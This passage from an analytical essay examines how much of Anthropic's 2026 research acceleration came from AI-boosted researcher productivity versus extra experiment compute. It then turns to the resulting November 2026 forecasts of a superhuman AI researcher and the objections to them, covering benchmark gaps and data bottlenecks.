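Progress can also accelerate for a while when efficiency returns are below 1. If a company has more AI labour than it can use, the tasks that still need humans are the bottleneck, and automating them quickly speeds up progress. Progress slows only later, when AI labour becomes scarce. The temporary acceleration might be enough to get from AC to TED-AI.

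The same reasoning applies to tasks that AI never learns to do. If people always had to do 5% of research, an explosion would be impossible in the model, but at σ = 0.61 research output could still reach about 2,200 times what people would produce alone. At σ = 0 it could reach only 20 times, which could lengthen the interval considerably.

The model covers the approach to a SAR better than what comes after it. Its automated share of tasks gets closer to 100% but never reaches a SAR's full automation. If AI took over every task, the capability condition would no longer matter, and 56% of the draws would meet the remaining efficiency condition. Tadepalli says studying full automation would require a different model.

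Tadepalli's model also leaves out superhuman research taste. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, so the model can't produce the taste-only singularity behind the fastest runs of the AI Futures Model. Taste may also depend on inference compute. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' research taste, Claude Opus 5.0 got better results when it used more inference compute. The most intensive setup was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as Claude's ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more in total, but the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. If the gain is real, a company short of experiment compute could use some of its chips to let AI researchers think longer, though it could then run fewer of them.

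## Anthropic's faster progress in 2026: AI labour or research compute?

Most of the evidence so far comes from years when people did nearly all the research. By 2026, AI was doing enough of Anthropic's research for outsiders to look for its effect on the company's progress. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI probably caused most of the speedup. Three weeks later, Tadepalli replied that much of the speedup was due to the compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

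### What METR could see

A small team from METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount. It also interviewed about 15 employees. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

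ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish's statement that revealing the causes of the speedup could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement about compute largely on trust.

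### How much faster

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

The interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give a speed-up of anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

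The evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included these newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could also show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, which would be much weaker evidence about what happens next.

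METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on real work. METR adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

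Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Even so, staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, not from fully autonomous work. Because this happened before AC, it is evidence about how labour and compute combine, but it doesn't measure the takeoff interval.

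### How much more each researcher gets done

The case for crediting AI depends on researcher uplift, which is how much AI multiplies a researcher's output. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Software developers in a trial METR ran in early 2025 even got the direction of the effect wrong, thinking AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

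Anthropic's official statements were more cautious than its staff's. In April 2026 the company said AI was well short of doubling its overall pace. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, though it was less sure of this than before.

In July 2026 Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from code output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. Code is only part of the job, so Kwa starts from a Cobb-Douglas formula:

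researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^β

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, not the β for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable. If AI helps only with coding, uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83.

The answer barely depends on how well extra code can replace a researcher's other work. In the next table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and that other work.

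| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use alone, so researchers shift their time to other work. To produce eight times the code in less time, they would need AI to have made coding enormously faster, and the time this frees still raises their output. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup produces the same amount of code. The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck, because it is closest when code output has grown about 7.4-fold and weakens as growth moves away from that figure.

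Code quality is a bigger problem. If AI speeds up important code less than routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With Kwa's central figure of 1.83, useful code at Anthropic has grown only 4.4-fold, and uplift is about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be producing tools they would never have bothered to write by hand.

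On the other hand, even a 1.3-fold speedup in work other than coding would raise the basic estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

### From researchers to research

A company whose researchers get 2.5 times as much done doesn't progress 2.5 times as fast, because they still need chips to test their ideas. To estimate the effect on the company, Kwa and Tadepalli both use a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

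pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

This is a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour weight of 0.55, where labour means the speed at which researchers work rather than their number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold uplift as AI help worth as much to the company as its technical staff working four hours for every one, without AI.

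Greenblatt's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with somewhat different constants. Its compute exponent of 0.45 is very close to what that model implies. Cutting experiment compute to a tenth would slow research to 35% of its pace in Greenblatt's model, compared with 36% in the AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings. The AI Futures Model's figure comes from thought experiments about human researchers, so this agreement is not independent evidence that 0.45 is right.

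With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes an uplift of 3.52. Greenblatt thinks doubling the pace of overall AI progress would take an uplift of about five. The figures of 3.52 and five are compatible if about a third of overall progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide. Anthropic had suggested that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if the staff's fourfold figure were right. Greenblatt is very sceptical of both that suggestion and the fourfold figure, and guessed in the spring that the true uplift from Mythos was only about 1.55.

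### Tadepalli's reply

These conversions assume that Anthropic's experiment compute stays the same when its researchers become more productive. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the company would have a strong incentive to increase that compute.

The reason is that in Greenblatt's formula, extra labour makes every chip more valuable. If researchers become twice as productive, one more chip for experiments is worth 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as much as before. A company that can buy chips at a constant price should keep adding them until the last one is again worth only what it costs. That happens when experiment compute has doubled too. In general, if AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company should have K times the experiment compute it would otherwise have had:

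K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Research becomes K times as fast, and on a log scale 55% of that speedup comes from the labour and 45% from the extra chips. On Tadepalli's argument, the 80% that METR credited to AI is the combined effect of the labour and the chips. AI labour then accounts for 55% of that 80%, or 44% of the total. The next table applies these shares to METR's estimate of 1.9.

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Speedup from this cause |
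|---|---|---|
| More productive researchers | 44% | 1.33 |
| Extra experiment compute | 36% | 1.26 |
| Other causes | 20% | 1.14 |
| Together | 100% | 1.9 |

METR's findings are compatible with this. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a company could use far more chips for experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. The company would also see no bottleneck in experiment compute as long as it could keep adding chips.

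Staff remarks offer some support. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, one Anthropic researcher said they were now limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. Others described trying many more ideas at once. But the first remark could equally mean that compute had not kept up with labour, in which case AI labour would deserve more of the credit.

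The larger weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Figures on how fast the company's experiment compute grew before and after October 2025 would settle much of the argument. Compute was already growing quickly in the earlier period, so it can explain an acceleration only if it rose above that trend. To explain the 1.67-fold speedup that METR's 80% represents, experiment compute would have to be 1.67 times its trend level. If it had been on course to triple in a year, for example, it would have had to grow fivefold.

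METR and Tadepalli may also both be right, because their percentages may measure different things. If AI had not made researchers more productive, then on Tadepalli's account Anthropic would have had no reason to add the extra chips, and the whole 80% would have disappeared. That makes METR's figure a reasonable estimate of AI's total effect. With the same AI but no extra chips, Anthropic's progress would have been about 1.5 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. This second comparison is the relevant one for deciding whether to limit research compute, a policy that Tadepalli says the result favours.

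Some of the extra chips may have had nothing to do with researcher uplift. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, points out that revenue pays for compute, and that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. With that much new money, Anthropic might have expanded its experiments even without the uplift. In that case, the contribution of those extra chips shouldn't count towards AI's 80%.

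### Rising costs, slow changes and other exponents

Tadepalli's 44% assumes that each extra chip costs the same. In practice, Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers, so each one is likely to cost more as experiments use more chips. The next table shows what the formula gives when this cost rises with each doubling of experiment compute.

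| Cost of the last chip, per doubling of compute | Best increase in compute when labour doubles | AI labour's share of the joint effect | AI labour's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.4-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.28-fold | 77% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.23-fold | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times | 1.16-fold | 85% | 68% |

Even a moderate rise in costs puts AI labour's share back above half, but it would return to the full 80% only if Anthropic had added no chips in response to the extra labour. The table may also overstate labour's share. If labour and experiments substitute less easily than in a Cobb-Douglas function, extra labour raises the value of a chip by more, which gives the company a reason to buy more chips.

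Anthropic may also have been unable to move its compute quickly. For AI labour to account for 80% of the joint effect, experiment compute must have risen by less than a third of the amount the formula recommends. Barlark reports that Tadepalli finds this hard to believe after a whole year, since leading companies constantly reconsider how they divide their chips. But getting new chips is harder than reassigning existing ones, and a company with rapidly growing sales would be reluctant to take chips away from its customers. An incomplete adjustment seems quite likely, although one as small as a third is harder to defend.

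The exponents matter at least as much. With a labour exponent of 0.9, AI labour would account for 72% of the acceleration, close to METR's figure. But the labour weight of 0.25 to 0.41 implied by OpenAI's 2024 budget would reduce AI labour's share to between 20% and 33%.

### Could uplift alone explain it?

The two accounts require different amounts of researcher uplift, so a good measurement could help to decide between them. Suppose AI caused 80% of the acceleration, directly or through the chips it made worth buying. With Greenblatt's exponents, the uplift since before October 2025 must have been:

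| Measured acceleration | Uplift needed with no extra compute | Uplift needed if compute keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 4.5 | 2.3 |

In the middle row, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 matches the account with no extra compute, while Greenblatt's 1.55 is closer to Tadepalli's. Neither estimate covers the right period. Both predate the October polls, in which reported productivity had doubled, and Kwa's compares 2026 with 2021–2024, so some of the uplift it measures came before the acceleration started. The staff's figure of 12 is too high for either account, since it would make research almost four times as fast even without extra chips.

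These requirements are probably too low. Larger training runs also raise benchmark scores, and METR doesn't think their contribution sped up. If larger runs had provided a third of the earlier progress, software research would have had to become about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, and the middle row would rise to 3.5 and 2.0. The correction is smaller if algorithms were already the main source of progress, as Kaplan says they have been in recent years. Making two years of progress in one also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirements further.

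The timing fits METR's view of late 2025. Code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's basic formula converts these figures to uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8, which Greenblatt's exponents convert to research speed multipliers of 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 with no extra compute. AI assistance alone would have sped up research fairly little at first, so an average acceleration of 1.9 over the whole period probably needed something else as well. Experiment compute is an obvious candidate, but so are new training methods developed with little help from AI.

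### When labour outgrows the supply of chips

Anthropic's experience suggests that a compute bottleneck need not slow a company's progress while the company can still buy more compute. Any shortage raises spending instead, because more productive researchers make the company want more chips. Kwa makes a similar point about growth in compute generally. Tripling compute every year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year even with no uplift. An eightfold increase in compute and an uplift of 3.52 would together raise research input about fivefold.

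But we can learn very little from 2026 about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. If the two grew in step, σ had no effect, because a company with K times as much of both does K times the research whatever the value of σ. If compute stayed fixed, σ still made little difference at any seriously proposed uplift. The next table gives the speedup with compute fixed and a labour weight of 0.55.

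| σ | 2.5 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The differences in the middle column are far too small to detect, because METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. With 100 times the labour, which is closer to what the fast takeoff models assume, the difference is between a gap of months and a gap of years.

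Buying more chips would also be much harder at that stage. To keep pace with a 100-fold increase in labour, experiment compute would also have to grow 100-fold, which would take 3.3 years if it quadrupled every year and 6.6 years if it doubled. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, so the leading companies can sustain fast growth for now by taking a larger share. Within a few years, their compute may be able to grow only as fast as total chip production. METR's finding of no significant bottleneck covers only the 12 months after October 2026.

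## The forecasts of November 2026 and the objections to them

Five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

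This was a large change for everyone involved. Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030, according to a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%.

METR's report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues convert its estimates for Anthropic into a 1.7-fold speedup in progress due to AI. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. At that time, the group thought the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic now seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario, measured by how much AI speeds up progress.

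### What changed in the method

The modellers did not change the AI Futures Model or its parameter ranges. They ran it many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. They also made several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
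| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's share of automated research keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

A rough calculation explains the February date. In the median surviving run, AI had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The best researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above that. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026) reports that taste in the AI Futures Model improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Closing the gap would therefore take about a year at that pace, or about six months at twice the pace, which gives a date around the end of March. Further acceleration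 brings it forward to February. The simple extrapolation of taste gives a later date because it usually starts from a lower level and leaves out further acceleration.

The model's compute projection didn't change. It has compute growing about 2.8-fold a year, however fast AI improves. In August, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the modellers hadn't revised their projections of compute and staff since the previous December, although Halstead had come to expect more investment than they assumed.

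The fixed projection could bias the filter. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic added more experiment compute than the projection allows. If so, some of the 1.7-fold speedup came from the extra chips. On Tadepalli's figures, more productive researchers alone would have sped up progress only about 1.3-fold. A simulated company without the extra chips can match the 1.7-fold speedup only if its AI is better than Anthropic's was, so the runs that pass the filter would be too close to SAR.

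Filtering runs can also change the effective settings without anyone editing them. A run is more likely to pass the filter if its sampled settings include a weak compute bottleneck or fast improvement in taste, so both are probably more common in the remaining runs than in the original set.

The result is sensitive to how quickly the speedup arrived. The forecast dates moved later when the modellers also required the speedup to be only 1.2 in May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the part of the speedup above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months. In most runs that matched only the November figure, the speedup was rising even faster.

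Kokotajlo's version of the model gave such a speedup less than a 4% chance, which suggests that the model may also be wrong in ways that filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no strong conclusions. The simpler methods offer some protection against errors in the model, but several rely on the same Anthropic data.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of those data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's redacted report left out too much, and reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that much more concrete evidence was needed. The low end of what METR considers plausible is a 1.3-fold acceleration, with 80% of it due to AI. AI's contribution would then be about 1.2-fold, the figure the modellers used for May.

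Mowshowitz thinks SAR is somewhat less than 50% likely in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the revision and worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### An earlier start and a shorter interval

Most of the revision concerns when takeoff starts. Lifland's SAR median moved by about three years, more than twice Lifland's earlier median of 1.25 years for the whole interval from AC to TED-AI.

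The new dates also imply a short interval between AC and TED-AI. Bodkin gives July 2027 as the AI Futures Project's median for TED-AI, five months after the filtered model's median for SAR. AC can't come later than SAR by definition, so if no company had an AC in early November 2026, a run that reached SAR in February would take less than four months to get there from AC. If it then reached TED-AI in July, the whole interval would be at most about eight months. The difference between two medians isn't necessarily the typical interval, but dates this close to the present leave little room for a much longer one.

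The forecasters' own odds imply a longer interval between SAR and TED-AI. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which puts their medians on either side of the end of 2027. If SAR arrived in mid-2027, that would suggest an interval of roughly half a year, with considerable uncertainty.

Kokotajlo's interval may have changed very little. His August forecast put SAR around the end of 2028, and a commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that his median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. That means early 2029 at the latest, so his two medians were already close together.

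The evidence for the new interval is weaker than the evidence for the new start date. Four of the six methods stop at SAR. The filtered model continues to TED-AI, but it relies on the assumption that if AI improves quickly before SAR, it will keep doing so afterwards. Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software can sustain its own acceleration, which is one of the main points in dispute.

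At 2.8-fold a year, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold between February and July 2027, so nearly all the progress would have to come from software. The amount of experiment compute a company already had would still affect how fast its software improved.

An early start also avoids most of the slowdown in compute growth that lengthened earlier forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. It expected slower growth in training compute and human labour to delay takeoff further, before allowing for any help from AI. A company that reached TED-AI in 2027 would do so before most of that slowdown. If SAR slipped into the 2030s, slower compute growth could again make takeoff much longer.

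### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

The futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam disputes the premise that AI will soon drive its own acceleration. In a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam distinguishes five types of self-improvement. In the first, AI makes human researchers more productive. The next three involve increasing autonomy but still have diminishing returns, so each round of improvement makes the next one harder. Only the fifth has accelerating returns, which create a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence. Naam sees real progress on the first two types, no clear evidence of the third and no evidence of the fourth. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will lead to a runaway loop without a major conceptual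 breakthrough.

He does expect superintelligence in areas such as formal mathematics, where a machine can generate unlimited problems and check the answers itself. But even the best models need far more training data than people do, learn unreliably from experience and fail at some tasks that people find easy. These weaknesses could delay TED-AI even at a company with plenty of chips.

Limited compute can also cause diminishing returns, because extra researchers achieve less when they have to share the same experiments. The loop is about 1.6 times too weak to reach the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, judging by the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported earlier in 2026. It would be about five times too weak if experiments mattered so much that labour had a weight of only one third.

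That is the bottom of Naam's range, and the weight on experiment compute accounts for two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The calculation differs from Naam's, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that scarce experiments could account for most of a shortfall this size, even when the underlying returns to research are close to 1.

A loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up progress. In the common equations, if chips and human staff grow steadily and the loop has a fraction g of the strength it needs to sustain itself, long-run progress is 1/(1−g) times as fast as it would be without feedback. Naam estimates that g is between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would speed up progress by 11% to 25%. A loop with half the required strength would double the pace. A takeoff could therefore last only months without a runaway loop, but probably not if the loop is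 as weak as Naam estimates, unless the milestones were very close together.

METR's 1.7-fold speedup, published two months later, seems too large for such a weak loop. In a second essay that November, Naam replied that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. If they are right, compute contributed more to the speedup than the AI Futures Project assumed, and Anthropic's record is weaker evidence that AI can accelerate research without more compute.

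### Benchmarks and real research

Naam also argues that popular forecasts rely on tests much easier than real research. In the September essay, Naam used figures from OpenAI on how often its models finished internal research tasks without human help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, with little sign of improvement by July.

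To compare this with benchmarks, he used a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By November he also had data from Google.

| Company and essay | Horizon on internal tasks, 80% success | Horizon implied by benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 16 |
| OpenAI, November | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |
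| Google, November | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

The November figure for OpenAI already includes an adjustment for vague or impossible tasks and for broken tools. These problems matter a great deal at an 80% threshold, because a model that fails one task in ten regardless of length has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

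Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the work might finish up to 10 times faster. Correcting for the full factor of 10 would reduce the gap to three- to fourfold. The messiness of real work may explain the rest, since benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had earlier estimated a much smaller gap, with AI's time horizon two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. It reported no sign that this gap was growing quickly. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it estimated that AI's horizon at 50% success was about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. Naam uses an 80% success rate, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But both suggest that a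 single time horizon poorly summarizes what AI can do, because performance depends heavily on how easily someone can check the work.

The gap's effect on takeoff depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings of the time horizon, or 1.8 years at METR's measured doubling time of 131 days. It would delay AC and SAR by that long but wouldn't lengthen the interval between milestones. If the horizon on real tasks is also doubling more slowly, as Naam argues, automation will take longer at every stage. His evidence covers only June to October 2026.

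Neither a constant nor a growing gap implies a shortage of compute. Extra chips might help a model by giving it more attempts at a task, but someone still has to recognise the successful one.

METR's finding that research has sped up is also compatible with AI working alone only on short tasks, because most of the gain so far has come from AI helping people. The Indian Express reports that METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. To become a SAR, though, AI would have to carry out weeks or months of research without help, and Naam's objection is stronger there.

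The AI Futures Project had already moved away from time horizons by August. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was twofold at the time, that the amount above 1 would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20-fold at AC. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in about May 2028. Naam's criticism of benchmark charts doesn't directly affect that calculation. Its weak point is the estimate of uplift, which still relies partly on what employees say about their own productivity.

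### Data as a separate bottleneck

A company could have plenty of chips and still lack the data to train the next model. Much of what people know about their jobs isn't written down, and some of what AI would need to know depends on studies that nobody has done. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes this case, drawing on Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher who thinks such gaps could add several years to takeoff.

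Reed's example is the chipmaker TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, he suspects the company would need months of recordings before training could begin. The first attempt at training wouldn't work, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. AI research has similar hidden skills, such as running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects. Reed also expects automated researchers to be relatively bad at inventing new paradigms, which they might need to get around the shortage.

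Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for leading AI developers, already sees a shortage of experts. To train models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs people skilled at attacking models, who are in limited supply. He thinks raw recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that AI will need enormous numbers of examples from people in every field it is meant to master.

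Compute can replace some of this data. A company can generate mathematics or coding problems, keep the ones whose answers it can check, and train on them. Transformer mentions guesses that data generation takes around 20% of compute. But a model that doesn't understand a messy real-world job can't produce good examples of it, and the company can't identify the wrong examples just by adding chips.

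Davidson replies that better algorithms also reduce the need for data. People show this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. An AI that can quickly learn law, games and drug discovery has probably found a general way of learning, so it might need only a little human data in each new field. Davidson also expects AI companies, which already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, to pay for whatever else they need.

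To see how strong this reply could be, suppose TED-AI would need ten years of data collection with today's algorithms, and the company collects data at a constant rate.

| How often the amount of data needed halves | Time until the company has enough |
|---|---|
| Never | 10 years |
| Every year | 2.2 years |
| Every six months | 1.4 years |
| Every three months | 0.9 years |

Even slow improvement removes most of the delay. But the example assumes that all the missing data can be collected in advance and that better algorithms reduce the need for every kind of data. If Reed is right, the company has to gather some data, train on it, find out what is missing and start again. Three six-month rounds would take a year and a half, however efficient the algorithms became.

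The AI Futures Model leaves this problem out by assuming that data improves in proportion to algorithms. In August, Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would make the forecast dates a bit later, at least if synthetic data turned out to be unreliable.

Bodkin's version of the model gives an idea of how large the effect could be. It divides research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose gains carry over to large models, which AI can practise because the results are measurable. The other is judging whether a better score reflects a real improvement, which is much harder to check and may require evidence from real-world use. In Bodkin's baseline, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves the first skill by three standard deviations and the second by only half a standard deviation.

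With those settings, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027. Both cases use the same projection of compute growth, so the 20-month difference comes entirely from slower learning of one kind of judgement. The exact delay means little because the figure of half a standard deviation is an assumption, but a company in this position could have all the chips in the projection and still wait much longer for TED-AI.
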